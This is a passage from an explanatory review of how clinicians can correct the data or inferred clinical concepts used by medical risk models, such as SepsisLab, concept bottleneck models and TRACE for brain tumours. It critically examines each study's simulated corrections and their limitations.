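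On screen, a solid line shows the patient's past risk and a dashed line shows the projected risk, with a grey band for the uncertainty. When the clinician selects a test, a red line and band show the software's estimate of how the result would change the projection. The red line contains no new information about the patient because the software has only sampled likely results, and the actual result might be well outside the sampled range.

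When the laboratory reports the result, the software replaces the estimate with it and recalculates the risk. Most results at Ohio State University's hospital arrive within 30 to 60 minutes, soon enough for the same hour's prediction. The result also enters the network's patient state and affects later predictions. It can't fill earlier gaps, so after a blood sample at 17:00, the lactate value for 14:00 is still an estimate.

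### The reported 11% gain

The Microbiologist (2024), a news site, reported that adding 8% of the recommended data improved SepsisLab's accuracy by 11%. Yin and colleagues' paper, which reports the experiment, doesn't give that figure and measures AUROC, not accuracy. The closest match is on Ohio State's own data, where AUROC rose by 0.106, from 0.823 to 0.929. That rise compares adding 8% of extra measurements with adding 2%, not with adding none.

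| Dataset | 2% added, ranked | 8% added, ranked | 8% added, random | All recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (Boston) | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.785 | 0.837 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.795 | 0.840 | 0.793 | 0.849 |
| Ohio State | 0.823 | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.934 |

On the two public datasets, the same increase from 2% to 8% added less than half as much. A small number of well-chosen tests did almost as well as everything in the record, and 2% chosen by rank beat 8% chosen at random. Part of the ranking method's advantage comes from the extra training step, but without it the method still beat random choice, reaching 0.810, 0.814 and 0.881 with 8% added.

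All the additions were simulated. Yin and colleagues took old records, hid the laboratory tests, and had the software reveal the results that the ranking selected. If nobody had done the selected test at that time, the software inserted an estimate based on the patient's other values. Lactate was missing about 90% of the time, so this could have happened often. In those cases, the experiment can't be used to judge what a hospital would gain by doing the test. Patients with sepsis made up about 30% of the data, compared with 3.3% of the hospitalisations that Tuttle and colleagues analysed, so a ward should expect far more false alarms for every true one than in the experiment.

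*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* found a larger gain in a separate simulation on MIMIC-III. The AUROC was 0.79 with all laboratory tests hidden, 0.89 with 9.6% of them restored, and 0.90 with all of them restored. The two experiments used the same database but different versions of the system, which evidently affects the size of the gain.

### What six clinicians thought of SepsisLab

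In a small study with clinicians, five doctors and a nurse from one hospital each spent about half an hour with a prototype containing data from ten MIMIC-III patients, five of whom had sepsis. They thought aloud as they used it and then answered questions. All six liked the test recommendations and said they would use them. However, some doubted whether such a complex model would be reliable, and one warned against showing too much information at once.

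*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* doesn't report whether the clinicians diagnosed sepsis more accurately with the SepsisLab prototype, which wasn't connected to the hospital's record software. The researchers had designed SepsisLab around the same six clinicians' earlier complaints about Epic's sepsis model, so the clinicians were likely to respond well to it.

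One doctor said that if the model needed certain tests, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." This enthusiasm is a little worrying. Ordering tests too late can delay treatment, but the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* notes that ordering them too early can cause unnecessary discomfort, increase the risk of anaemia and add to costs. SepsisLab's ranking formula doesn't account for these harms or for whether the result could change the patient's care. If a doctor would give antibiotics at any risk above 50%, narrowing the estimate from 60–90% to 70–80% wouldn't change the treatment.

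### Redrawing the risk curve in RiskFix

Sometimes a clinician doubts a prediction without knowing which input is wrong. *RiskFix* (Morgenshtern, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes software for recording that doubt, developed with a children's hospital for a model that predicts cardiac arrest in intensive care. The screen shows the last five minutes of predictions as a line, with a point every 30 seconds at low, medium or high risk. A clinician who disagrees drags the newest point of a second, dashed line to the level they think is right, and can add a comment. They can't move older points, because knowing what happened next would influence their judgement.

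The software stores the new value for data scientists, who can use it to check or recalibrate the model. The new value doesn't change the patient's record or the inputs to the next prediction. Suppose the pneumonia patient's doctor had such a tool at 17:30 and dragged her risk from 19% down to 4%. At 18:00 the model would use the same false lactate and probably predict about 19% again. Correcting the lactate could fix the 18:00 prediction, but it wouldn't change the model for the next patient.

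Treating an error in the record as an error in the model could make the model worse. A risk of 19% may be reasonable for someone whose lactate really is 6.1. If data scientists retrained the model to predict 4% from that record, with the 6.1 still in it, they would be teaching it to ignore a dangerous lactate. If the clinician commented that the lactate was a typing error, the data scientists would know to correct the record first.

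RiskFix also counts no response as agreement, so clinicians don't have to confirm every prediction. But the data are then the same whether a nurse agrees with the model or is too busy to look at the screen. An optional prompt collects the clinician's own assessment before the prediction appears, which should make that assessment more independent.

Six clinicians from outside the team tried the software in a simulated intensive care unit, where the patient was a mannequin and some predictions deliberately didn't match its condition. The researchers used the clinicians' feedback to revise the design and planned a trial at the hospital. They haven't shown that the stored judgements improve a model. They also consider it an open problem how to apply occasional human ratings to a model whose scores are far more frequent and precise.

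### How record edits go wrong

Even a careful clinician can replace a wrong value with another wrong value, which then carries forward just as the first did. Suppose a doctor doubts a lactate of 6.1 from 14:20, takes a new sample at 17:45, gets 1.6, and types that over the old entry. If the 6.1 was a typing error, the record is now correct. But if the patient's lactate really was 6.1 and fell after she received fluids, both results were true and the edit has erased one of them. The software should change an old result only if the laboratory confirms that it was wrong.

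SepsisLab's uncertainty band offers little protection against a false value. The calculation assigns a σ only to missing values, so it treats every recorded value as exact. If somebody enters the false lactate of 6.1, the band around the pneumonia patient's risk would probably narrow even though the prediction has become worse. The Microbiologist reported that the added data reduced SepsisLab's uncertainty from missing values by 70%, but entering wrong values would reduce it too. An hour later, the lactate counts as missing again unless there is a new result. If the software then recommends repeating the test, the repeat could expose the mistake.

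A user who corrects one entry can easily overlook others related to it. SepsisLab's inputs include sodium, chloride, bicarbonate and the anion gap, which laboratories usually calculate by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium. With a sodium of 140, a chloride of 104 and a bicarbonate of 24, the gap is a normal 12. If the sodium is mistyped as 150, the gap becomes 22, which suggests a dangerous build-up of acid. A doctor who then corrects only the sodium leaves the model with a gap of 22, which is inconsistent with the other three values. Kwon and colleagues' editor relies on the user to change related entries, and their analyst had to delete the painkillers as well as the injuries.

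Clinicians cannot see some of the related entries. The model in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* fills gaps by repeating the last measured value for a limited time, which varies with the type of measurement. It could therefore reuse a lactate of 6.1 from 14:20 at 15:00 and 16:00. If a clinician corrects the original value, the copies disappear only if the software fills the gaps again. SepsisLab's estimates also need to be recalculated after a correction, because a false lactate can distort the estimates of other missing tests. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* warns that even ordinary gap-filling may alter how measurements relate to one another over time, and recommends work on methods that account for the uncertainty. HealthArc, from 2026, has less of this problem because it updates its patient state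 only when an entry arrives and so has no hourly gaps to fill.

An edited history can also be unlike anything in the training data. A RetainVis user could add chemotherapy to the record of a patient without cancer, or compress six months of visits into a week, and the model would still return a risk. Its AUROC of 0.954 was measured on real histories, so it is little guide to how far to trust the risk for an edited one. A correction that makes the whole record accurate usually makes it more realistic too, but a partial correction can make it less realistic, as with the sodium and the anion gap.

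Even an accurate new measurement can be misleading if the model prompted it. *MGP-AttTCN*, which presents another sepsis model, points out that the absence of a test reflects a decision by professionals and implies what they believe about the patient. Doctors tend to measure lactate when they are worried, so a model can learn that the mere presence of a lactate result is a bad sign. SepsisAI's model could learn this easily because its designers mark any gap they can't fill with −1. If software then recommends a lactate test for a patient nobody was worried about, the result may raise her predicted risk even if it is normal. Yin and colleagues' simulation couldn't detect this effect because every real result it revealed came from a test that staff had ordered for their own reasons.

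## Correcting the clinical findings a model infers

A model can infer a wrong finding from an accurate record. For example, an ultrasound image may show a breast lesion with a smooth margin, while the model infers an irregular margin, a warning sign of cancer. The radiologist has no wrong entry to edit, but a concept bottleneck model lets her correct the inferred finding.

In this design, often written x → c → y, a network g predicts the concepts, ĉ = g(x), and a second network f predicts the outcome from them alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). To correct a concept, the software replaces one value in ĉ and runs f again. Suppose a model gives the lesion 0.9 for an irregular margin and 0.2 for an irregular shape, and f calculates a score of 3 × margin + 2 × shape − 2. The score is 1.1, which converts to a 75% risk of cancer by the same formula as in RetainVis. If the radiologist changes the margin to 0, the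 score falls to −1.6 and the risk to 17%.

This works only because f receives no information other than the concepts. Many networks instead predict the concepts and the outcome side by side from the same image, so changing a concept does not change the predicted outcome.

### Training order and unfamiliar values

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design and made correction its main attraction. They compared three ways of training it:

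- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts from the images, while f learns to predict the outcome from the reference concepts. During training, f never receives g's predictions.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from the concepts that g predicts.
- Joint: g and f learn together, and the training minimises the error in the outcome plus λ times the error in the concepts. With a small λ, the model can distort the concepts if that improves the outcome.

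"Sequential" here refers to the order of training, not to prediction over time. Each model in this comparison makes a single prediction from a single image.

The training method matters because a correction gives f a reference value, and f may have learned only from predicted ones. Suppose that 10% of lesions with a smooth margin and 50% of those with an irregular margin are cancerous, and that the network g nearly always outputs 0.3 for a smooth margin and 0.7 for an irregular one. If f is a straight line and training is sequential, f learns that the risk in per cent is 100ĉ − 20, which is right for both values. But when a radiologist correctly confirms an irregular margin by entering 1, the predicted risk rises to 80%, which is 30 points too high.

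With independent training, f learns 10 + 40c from the reference values 0 and 1. If a clinician enters 1, f predicts 50%. Without a correction, f receives 0.7 and predicts 38%, which is too low. Independent training should therefore do better when clinicians correct the concepts and worse when they don't.

### The knee X-ray experiment

Koh and colleagues found this pattern in 36,369 knee X-rays. Their models predicted the severity grade of a patient's osteoarthritis, from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Without corrections, the root mean square error (roughly the typical error, in grades) was 0.435 with independent training, 0.418 with either of the other methods, and 0.441 for an ordinary network without concepts.

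Software simulated the corrections by replacing the predicted concepts for each X-ray with the values a radiologist had recorded, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most in a separate set of X-rays. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When the software corrected all ten, the independently trained model had the lowest error.

Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model with λ = 0.01, because the model's version of each concept no longer matched the radiologists'. Corrections also helped less when f was a single linear layer than when it was a small three-layer network, which Koh and colleagues couldn't explain. The linear models had been about as accurate before correction, so a developer could not have predicted the difference from that accuracy.

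The experiment was a favourable test because radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade, so the software was supplying part of the grade's definition. Findings less closely tied to the outcome would probably help less. Koh and colleagues think one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, since a single reader recorded most of the concepts, but they say testing this would need careful studies with people.

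They also removed eight findings because at least 95% of the X-rays didn't show them. Bone cysts were among these, so a radiologist who noticed one would have no way to enter it.

Corrections pose a further difficulty in models that predict categories, because these models may pass f a raw score for each concept instead of a probability. The sequential and joint models did this in a second experiment, on photographs of birds. A correction sets a concept's probability to exactly 0 or 1, which corresponds to an infinite score, so the software instead inserted an unusually low or high score from the training data. Passing probabilities to f made corrections work better in the joint model, but raised its error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

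A concept need not cause the outcome for correcting it to improve the prediction. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Correcting the model's finding to show that the knee is swollen can improve its estimate of arthritis, even if treating the swelling would leave the arthritis unchanged.

### Breast ultrasound

Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, built a model around five properties that radiologists use to describe a lesion: its shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and the appearance of the tissue behind it. The model finds the lesion, classifies each property as suggesting cancer or not, and then predicts whether the lesion is cancerous. They trained the model sequentially. Their dataset had 8,854 images from 994 women, 249 of whom had cancer.

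These corrections were also simulated. One radiologist had described all the lesions in advance, without knowing which women had cancer, and software used her descriptions to correct the model's mistakes. For each concept the model got wrong, minimal correction raised the probability of the right class to 0.51, and maximal correction raised it to 0.99. The table shows the AUROC for cancer.

| Final predictor | No correction | Minimal | Maximal |
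|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, concepts only | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Nonlinear, concepts only | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Nonlinear, with a side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

The same correct findings improved the predictions of both concepts-only models when the software entered them as values close to 0.5, but worsened them when it entered values close to 0 or 1. Bunnell and colleagues suggest that this happened because f was trained on g's uncertain outputs, which included few values near 0 or 1. The straight-line example shows a similar pattern. If g mistakenly gave an irregular margin a value of 0.3, changing it to 0.51 would raise the predicted risk from 10% to 31%, but changing it to 0.99 would raise it to 79%, well above the true 50%.

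A radiologist would only click "irregular", so the software's designers would have to choose the number, and in this model the obvious choice would do harm. (The paper's abstract reports a smaller gain, from 0.876 to 0.885. In the detailed results, 0.876 is the score of a comparison model without concepts, under a stricter test of whether the model had located the lesion.)

The side channel is one extra number that f receives from the image and that doesn't represent any named finding. Adding it gave the best uncorrected score, but minimal corrections then had no effect. Bunnell and colleagues take this to mean that f relied on the side channel instead of the concepts. That can't be the whole explanation, because maximal correction still lowered the score to 0.851.

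How often the inserted values were right is also debatable. When a second radiologist described a sample of the lesions, the two radiologists agreed well about margins (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the tissue behind the lesion (0.31). The model also performed worst on that property. Bunnell and colleagues had excluded 172 images in which the first radiologist was unsure about the lesion's location or one of its properties, so the experiment left out some of the cases where a real correction is most likely to be wrong.

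### Lung cancer survival

Ridzuan, Kassem and colleagues (2024), in *HuLP*, predict how long patients with cancer will survive. Their model infers the patient's age, sex, smoking history and the stage of the cancer from a scan, and then uses these concepts to estimate survival. It represents each concept with two lists of numbers, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and combines them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

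c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

A clinician can replace the predicted probability p with 1 or 0. To prepare the model for these corrections, the training software randomly replaced a quarter of the predicted probabilities with reference values, so the final predictor learned from both.

On scans from 320 patients with lung cancer, concordance was 0.606 without corrections and 0.712 with them. Ridzuan and colleagues confirmed in their reply to reviewers that no clinicians took part. Software inserted the recorded value of every concept that had one and left the others unchanged. One reviewer pointed out that the team had tested only perfect corrections, so the experiment can't show how much damage a wrong correction would do.

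The gain of 0.106 is large, but it mostly measures the benefit of adding information the hospital already had, such as the patient's age and sex. Ridzuan and colleagues compare their model with other methods using its score with the recorded values inserted, 0.712. Another model, which used the scan and the record together from the start, reached 0.740. Without the inserted values, their model scored lower than all five of the methods they compared it with, including two that used only the scan. It may still be useful when the record is incomplete, which was one of their aims.

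### Leakage

Even after a clinician corrects a concept, its representation can pass information to the final prediction that is not part of the concept's meaning, which is called leakage. In Ridzuan and colleagues' model, for example, a clinician can change p, but the model has calculated both c⁺ and c⁻ from the scan, and they can contain anything in the scan that helped predict survival during training.

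Suppose a breast ultrasound model represents "irregular margin" with two numbers. The first, m, is the finding itself. The second, h, has no name, but the model learned to set it to 1 whenever the image contained measuring marks, because staff at the training hospital added these marks mainly to lesions they found worrying. The final predictor calculates a score of 2m + 3h − 3.

A new hospital measures every lesion. One of its patients has a harmless lesion with a smooth margin, which the model wrongly classifies as irregular:

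- Before the correction, m = 1 and h = 1. The score is 2 and the predicted risk is 88%.
- The radiologist changes m to 0, but h is still 1. The score is 0 and the risk is 50%.
- If h were also 0, the score would be −3 and the risk about 5%.

The radiologist has corrected the only finding she can see, and the screen now shows a smooth margin next to a 50% risk of cancer. She might reasonably conclude that the model has detected some other sign of cancer.

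Leakage can also occur when each concept is a single number. A model might output 0.6 for an irregular margin in one kind of patient and 0.9 in another, and f can learn to use the difference. Replacing both values with 1 removes that difference and can make the prediction less accurate, even though the model had identified the finding correctly.

### Concepts from intensive-care records

The models above make one prediction from one image. Researchers have also built concepts from hospital measurements over time, but in the two main examples they used the concepts for explanation and did not test whether correcting a patient's concepts improves the predictions.

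Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the first six hours of intensive-care data to predict whether a patient would need drugs to raise their blood pressure. About 10% of the 15,552 patients did. The model first condenses each of 28 vital signs and laboratory tests into summaries, such as the average, the slope, and the share of time above a threshold. It then learns to combine the summaries into four concepts without concept labels. To limit the number of summaries in each concept, an algorithm starts with empty concepts and repeatedly adds the summary that most improves the AUROC.

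An intensive care specialist examined the results. One concept combined urine output, blood pressure and blood urea nitrogen, and looked like kidney function. Another version of the model, with similar accuracy, grouped a measure of blood clotting with breathing rate, which made no obvious sense to the specialist.

Since nobody defined these concepts beforehand, they have no reference values. A doctor may know that a patient's kidneys are failing, but not whether this mixture of summaries should be 0.4 or 1.3. Wu and colleagues tested changes to the concepts' definitions and found that moving a single measurement from one concept to another lowered the AUROC from 0.721 to between 0.585 and 0.635. This is evidence that the groupings mattered to the prediction, but the test changed the model for every patient without correcting information about any individual patient. Wu and colleagues leave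 open whether clinicians should label the concepts in advance or modify them during use.

*Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction* (Kumar, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts every hour whether a patient will die within 24 hours. The researchers chose six concepts that doctors already know: scores for the failure of the lungs, heart and circulation, liver, kidneys, nervous system and blood clotting. They trained and tested the model on 22,944 intensive-care stays. Adding the concepts did not significantly change its AUROC, which was above 0.9 with and without them.

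This model is a true sequential predictor, but it would be awkward to correct because each concept is the worst score an organ will reach over the next 24 hours. A doctor can't look that score up, so she would be replacing the model's forecast with her own. An experiment that inserted the reference values would give the model information from the future, so any gain would be weak evidence of a benefit in real use.

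The model also multiplies each organ score by a weight, which it calculates separately using the whole record. Suppose it predicts a kidney score of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives it a weight of 0.1. If a doctor raises the score to 0.8, the total rises by only 0.06, because the weight stays at 0.1, based on a record in which the kidneys seemed unimportant.

Finally, the correction would not last. The organ scores come from the patient state, and nothing flows back from them to it. If a doctor changed the kidney score at 17:30, the 18:00 update would infer a new one from the same record and the same state, and would probably repeat the mistake. The software could hold the doctor's value, but someone would have to decide for how long, since a kidney score that is right in the afternoon may be wrong by midnight. (TRACE, which the next section covers, links concepts across visits.)

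### Editing an ordinary network

Most medical networks have no concept layer. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a way to correct them anyway, by editing the list of numbers z in one of the network's internal layers:

1. Researchers train a small model q, called a probe, to estimate the concepts from z. This requires a modest set of examples with labelled concepts.
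2. The clinician supplies the concept values c′. The software searches for a new list z′ that minimises w · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). L is the difference between the probe's estimate and the clinician's values, d is the distance from the original list, and w sets the balance between them.
3. The rest of the network runs again from z′.

The software makes the smallest change to z that makes the probe's output match the value the clinician entered. Whether this changes the prediction depends on how the rest of the network uses z. Suppose z is (0.2, 0.6), and the probe estimates fluid in the lungs by adding the two numbers, which gives 0.8. The clinician sees no fluid and enters 0. The nearest pair that adds up to 0 is (−0.2, 0.2). If the network bases its prediction on the first number minus the second, that difference is −0.4 both before and after the edit, so the prediction stays the same.

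Something similar may have happened in Laguna and colleagues' main medical experiment. They used two public collections of chest X-rays and simulated the corrections with labels extracted from radiologists' reports. The corrections did not improve the ordinary networks' predictions. Laguna and colleagues suggest that these networks may not have relied much on the findings being corrected.

They then retrained the later layers of each network on edited lists, rewarding it for accurate predictions after a correction. The retrained networks benefited from corrections and overtook the concept bottleneck models. Before any corrections, the AUROC in the Boston collection was 0.808 for the retrained network, 0.789 for the original and 0.765 for the concept bottleneck model. Another approach, which turns a finished network into a bottleneck model by adding a concept layer, did much worse. Correcting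 its concepts made the predictions slightly more accurate, had no effect or made them less accurate.

Corrections were unusually powerful in this task, though, because the outcome was whether the X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were the individual findings. Anyone who knows that a patient has a fracture already knows that the answer is yes. The method would be more useful for an outcome that doctors can't work out from the findings.

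Laguna and colleagues' probe method might also offer a way to correct a patient state. In EHR-WM, for example, a probe could in principle find how lactate affects the state's unlabelled numbers, and the software could change them accordingly. Unlike a corrected organ score, that change would carry forward to later predictions. Laguna and colleagues tested only single predictions, so their results don't show whether such an edit would stay accurate over several steps.

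### When correcting concepts helps

Researchers struggle to learn from real data why corrections fail, because they rarely know which concepts determine the outcome or how many labels are wrong. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on these models in *Measuring What Matters* and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, while only six used the knee X-rays. They created artificial data instead and set the rule linking the concepts to the outcome themselves.

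The main task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. An ordinary network got 88% right. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model with different sets of concepts and sources of correction. The simulated expert and the language model were each right about 80% of the time on the first two sets.

| Concepts | No correction | Perfect corrections | Simulated expert | Language model |
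|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Those a person would list from examples | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| The same list, labelled by software | 71.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 |

The model beat the ordinary network by four points when it had the right concepts and perfect corrections. It stayed about two points behind when it used the concepts that a person would list, even with perfect corrections. The training examples included only six of the ten kinds of robot foot, so the list had no concept for the other four. The corrected model was 77% accurate on robots with those feet, compared with 92% on the rest. Similarly, a radiologist who sees a bone cyst can't add it by correcting the knee model, because the model has no concept for it. Three designs that were more elaborate, and let some extra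 information from the image through, didn't overtake the ordinary network either.

When software had assigned the concept labels during training, perfect corrections made the standard model much less accurate, in one case little better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues traced this to leakage by "correcting" each model with its own answers, rounded to 0 or 1, so that no finding changed. Accuracy fell by a similar amount because the models had been relying on the exact size of each number, which rounding removed. The researchers saw the same fall on two real datasets. A hospital could run this test before letting anyone correct a model, since it requires no clinicians or reference values for the concepts.

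Imperfect corrections brought much smaller gains. With the true concepts, the simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time, raised accuracy to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by correcting every concept the model was unsure of. This is probably because the expert also replaced some correct values with wrong ones. Correcting a concept makes sense only if the clinician is more reliable than the model on that finding.

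It also mattered which concepts the mistakes were about. Averaged over the different numbers of corrections, the expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model only 11%, although their overall accuracy was about the same. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly across concepts, while the language model did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that the bottleneck model most often got wrong. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the gains swapped too. The average accuracy of the people or software making corrections is therefore not much use without their accuracy on each concept.

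These robots are far simpler than patients, and Skirzyński and colleagues warn that accuracy may be lower on real data. But a medical developer could easily make one of the choices they tested. They prevented the final predictor from using the knees because the model couldn't detect them reliably. This raised accuracy before correction. Correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unrestricted model, which ended up more accurate. A developer who compared the two models without testing corrections would have chosen the restricted one.

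## Correcting linked measurements across scans and visits

Some findings depend on measurements from two visits. For example, a doctor compares the size of a brain tumour on two scans to judge whether it is growing. If a model gets both sizes wrong, correcting only one can make the comparison worse.

*TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) presents a concept bottleneck model that makes this comparison for glioblastoma, the most common malignant tumour that starts in the adult brain. It is the clearest medical example so far of a correction that must pass through several linked values before it reaches the prediction.

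### How TRACE compares two scans

TRACE assigns each pair of scans to one of the four categories in RANO 2.0, the criteria that specialists use to judge how a brain tumour is responding to treatment. The categories are complete response (no measurable tumour is left), partial response, stable disease and progressive disease. The model works in four steps:

1. A neural network processes both MRI scans, along with tumour outlines from a separate program, and estimates the size of the tumour on each scan. It estimates the volume in cm³ and the product of the two largest perpendicular diameters on a single slice, in cm².
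2. Fixed formulas turn the sizes into percentage changes. For volume, the change is 100 × (V₁ − V₀)/V₀, where V₀ comes from the first scan and V₁ from the second.
3. Fixed thresholds turn the changes into yes-or-no flags. One flag marks progression if the volume has grown by at least 40%, and another if the product of the diameters has grown by at least 25%. Two more mark a partial response, at falls of 65% and 50%. The volume flags stay off if V₀ is below 0.5 cm³, because percentage changes in a tiny tumour are unreliable.
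4. A small neural network, the final classifier, combines all of these values with the time between the scans and a flag for new tumours, and predicts the category.

The thresholds for volume and diameter are consistent. If a tumour grows equally in all directions, a 40% rise in volume corresponds to a 25% rise in the product of two diameters, since 1.4^(2/3) is about 1.25.

Steps 2 and 3 contain nothing learned, so when a clinician corrects a volume, the software can recalculate the change and the flags exactly. If a model inferred the volume, change and flags separately, she would have to correct each one. The final classifier receives a learned list of numbers for each measurement, not the images themselves. Tarek and colleagues acknowledge that these lists may contain more than the measurement, so leakage is still possible.

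### A correction that creates a false alarm

This invented example follows the volume flag alone. A tumour really grows from 12 to 15 cm³, a rise of 25%, which is well below the threshold for progression. The model underestimates both volumes, but in the same proportion:

| | First scan (cm³) | Second scan (cm³) | Change | Progression flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True volumes | 12 | 15 | +25% | Off |
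| Model's estimates | 10 | 12.5 | +25% | Off |
| Only the second corrected | 10 | 15 | +50% | On |
| Only the first corrected | 12 | 12.5 | +4% | Off |
| Both corrected | 12 | 15 | +25% | Off |

When the radiologist enters the true value for the second scan, the flag changes from right to wrong because the two errors had cancelled out and she removed only one.

Let ε₀ be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first estimate to the true volume, and let ε₁ be the same for the second. The model's estimate of V₁/V₀ is wrong by a factor of exp(ε₁ − ε₀). Correcting only the second scan changes this factor to exp(−ε₀), which is further from 1 whenever ε₁ has the same sign as ε₀ and is less than twice as large. In the example, ε₀ and ε₁ are both about −0.18. Errors like these would be common if the outlining program consistently missed the edge of the tumour.

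A false flag doesn't necessarily lead to a false diagnosis of progression, because the final classifier also uses the diameters, the volumes, the scan interval and any new tumours. Tarek and colleagues measured how much the predicted probabilities moved when they switched each concept from a low to a high value. The volume progression flag scored only 0.053, while the percentage change in the part of the tumour that doesn't take up contrast dye scored 0.195, the highest of any concept. In the example, though, the classifier would receive the false +50% as well as the false flag.

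Corrections could also do little to improve the volume flag, because it already matched the reference in 99% of pairs. The progression flag for diameters matched in only 40%.

### Training a model to expect corrections

Like Ridzuan and colleagues, Tarek and colleagues prepare their model for corrections by training it on a mixture of its own estimates and reference values. The software replaces each estimated size with the reference value at random, with a probability that rises from 30% to 80% over the first 15 passes through the data. It then recalculates the changes and flags, makes a second prediction, and adds a penalty for any disagreement with the first:

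D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of category i from the model's own estimates, and qᵢ is its probability from the mixture. The penalty is zero if the two predictions are identical.

The classifier can learn to reduce this penalty by responding less to corrections. Suppose there are only two categories and TRACE puts the probability of progression at 50%. The penalty is 0.02 if the reference values move the probability to 60% and 0.51 if they move it to 90%, whether or not the tumour is really progressing. The two predictions can also come to agree because both are right, since the rest of the training rewards accurate first predictions.

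Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, studied this problem in other models. They measure error by a loss that is higher the less probability a model gives to the true answer. Harm, H, is the average increase in loss that corrections cause, and useful gain, G, is the average decrease, so

loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G

Suppose half of all corrections lower the loss by 0.30 and the other half raise it by 0.10. Averaged over all corrections, G is 0.15 and H is 0.05, so the net improvement is 0.10. If a new training method made the model respond half as strongly, H would fall to about 0.025 and G to about 0.075. The net improvement would then be only 0.05, despite the lower H.

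Lai and colleagues found this trade-off in breast ultrasound when they compared training on the average loss across possible corrections with training on the worst case. They used experts' descriptions of each lesion as simulated corrections. When both kinds of model started from the same uncorrected predictions, worst-case training reduced harm but lost more useful gain in all 21 comparisons.

Corrections can also do less harm because the model's initial predictions are worse, which leaves less room for corrections to worsen them. Lai and colleagues tested a penalty for harmful corrections on bird photographs, using 80 different sets of concepts. The penalty reduced harm but increased the loss in all 80, and almost all of the increase in loss was present before any corrections were made. Developers who advertise "safer" corrections should therefore also report accuracy before and after correction.

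### What happened when software corrected TRACE

Tarek and colleagues used the public LUMIERE dataset, with 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four. About 64% of the pairs showed progressive disease, so they used macro F1 as their main measure.

Without corrections, TRACE's macro F1 averaged 0.477, ranging from 0.359 in one group to 0.696 in another. Three published models that don't use concepts scored between 0.500 and 0.616. TRACE's macro F1 rose to 0.709 on the simpler task of separating progression from everything else.

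Software simulated the corrections by replacing between one and eight of the model's 18 concepts with reference values, either ranked by how much correcting each had helped on its own or in random order. Averaged over one to eight corrections, macro F1 was 0.576 in ranked order and 0.392 in random order. After more than two corrections in random order, the model did worse than with none.

An appendix to the paper contains a separate run that conflicts with this result:

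| Number of corrections | Chosen order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.482 |
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.437 |
| 4 | 0.481 | 0.411 |
| 6 | 0.481 | 0.392 |

Here the chosen order didn't help, and it beat random order only because the random corrections did harm. Tarek and colleagues don't explain the difference between the runs. The score stayed the same to three decimal places through six corrections, which may mean that those corrections never affected the classifier's decisions. The harm from random corrections is the more dependable finding because it appears in both runs.

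They attribute that harm to partial corrections of linked values, as in the tumour example. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by correcting both scans' volumes together. Leakage could produce a similar pattern. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that standard concept models can make more errors when several concepts are corrected, and attributed this to leakage. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained to limit leakage became steadily more accurate as software corrected more groups of concepts in random order. However, the images weren't medical, and the concepts weren't calculated from one another as they are in TRACE.

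Tarek and colleagues also describe one patient whose disease was progressing but whom TRACE had placed in the complete response category. Correcting the dye-enhancing volume on the first scan and the non-enhancing volume on the second changed the prediction to progression, even though each comparison between scans still mixed a reference value with an estimate. A partial correction can evidently help, but one case is not enough to tell how often it does.

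### Why 0.576 is a best case

To choose the order, the software corrected each concept alone and checked how much the score improved in the same group of patients. Calculating that score requires the right category for every pair, which is what the model is supposed to predict and which a radiologist would not have. Tarek and colleagues also kept the version of each model that scored best on the test group, so even the uncorrected 0.477 is probably somewhat high.

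The reference measurements have a different weakness. Software, not a radiologist, calculated them from the same automatic tumour outlines that TRACE receives as input. A "correction" therefore replaced the network's estimate of a volume with a figure that a program could have calculated from the outline. If the outline missed part of the tumour, the corrected volume excluded it too.

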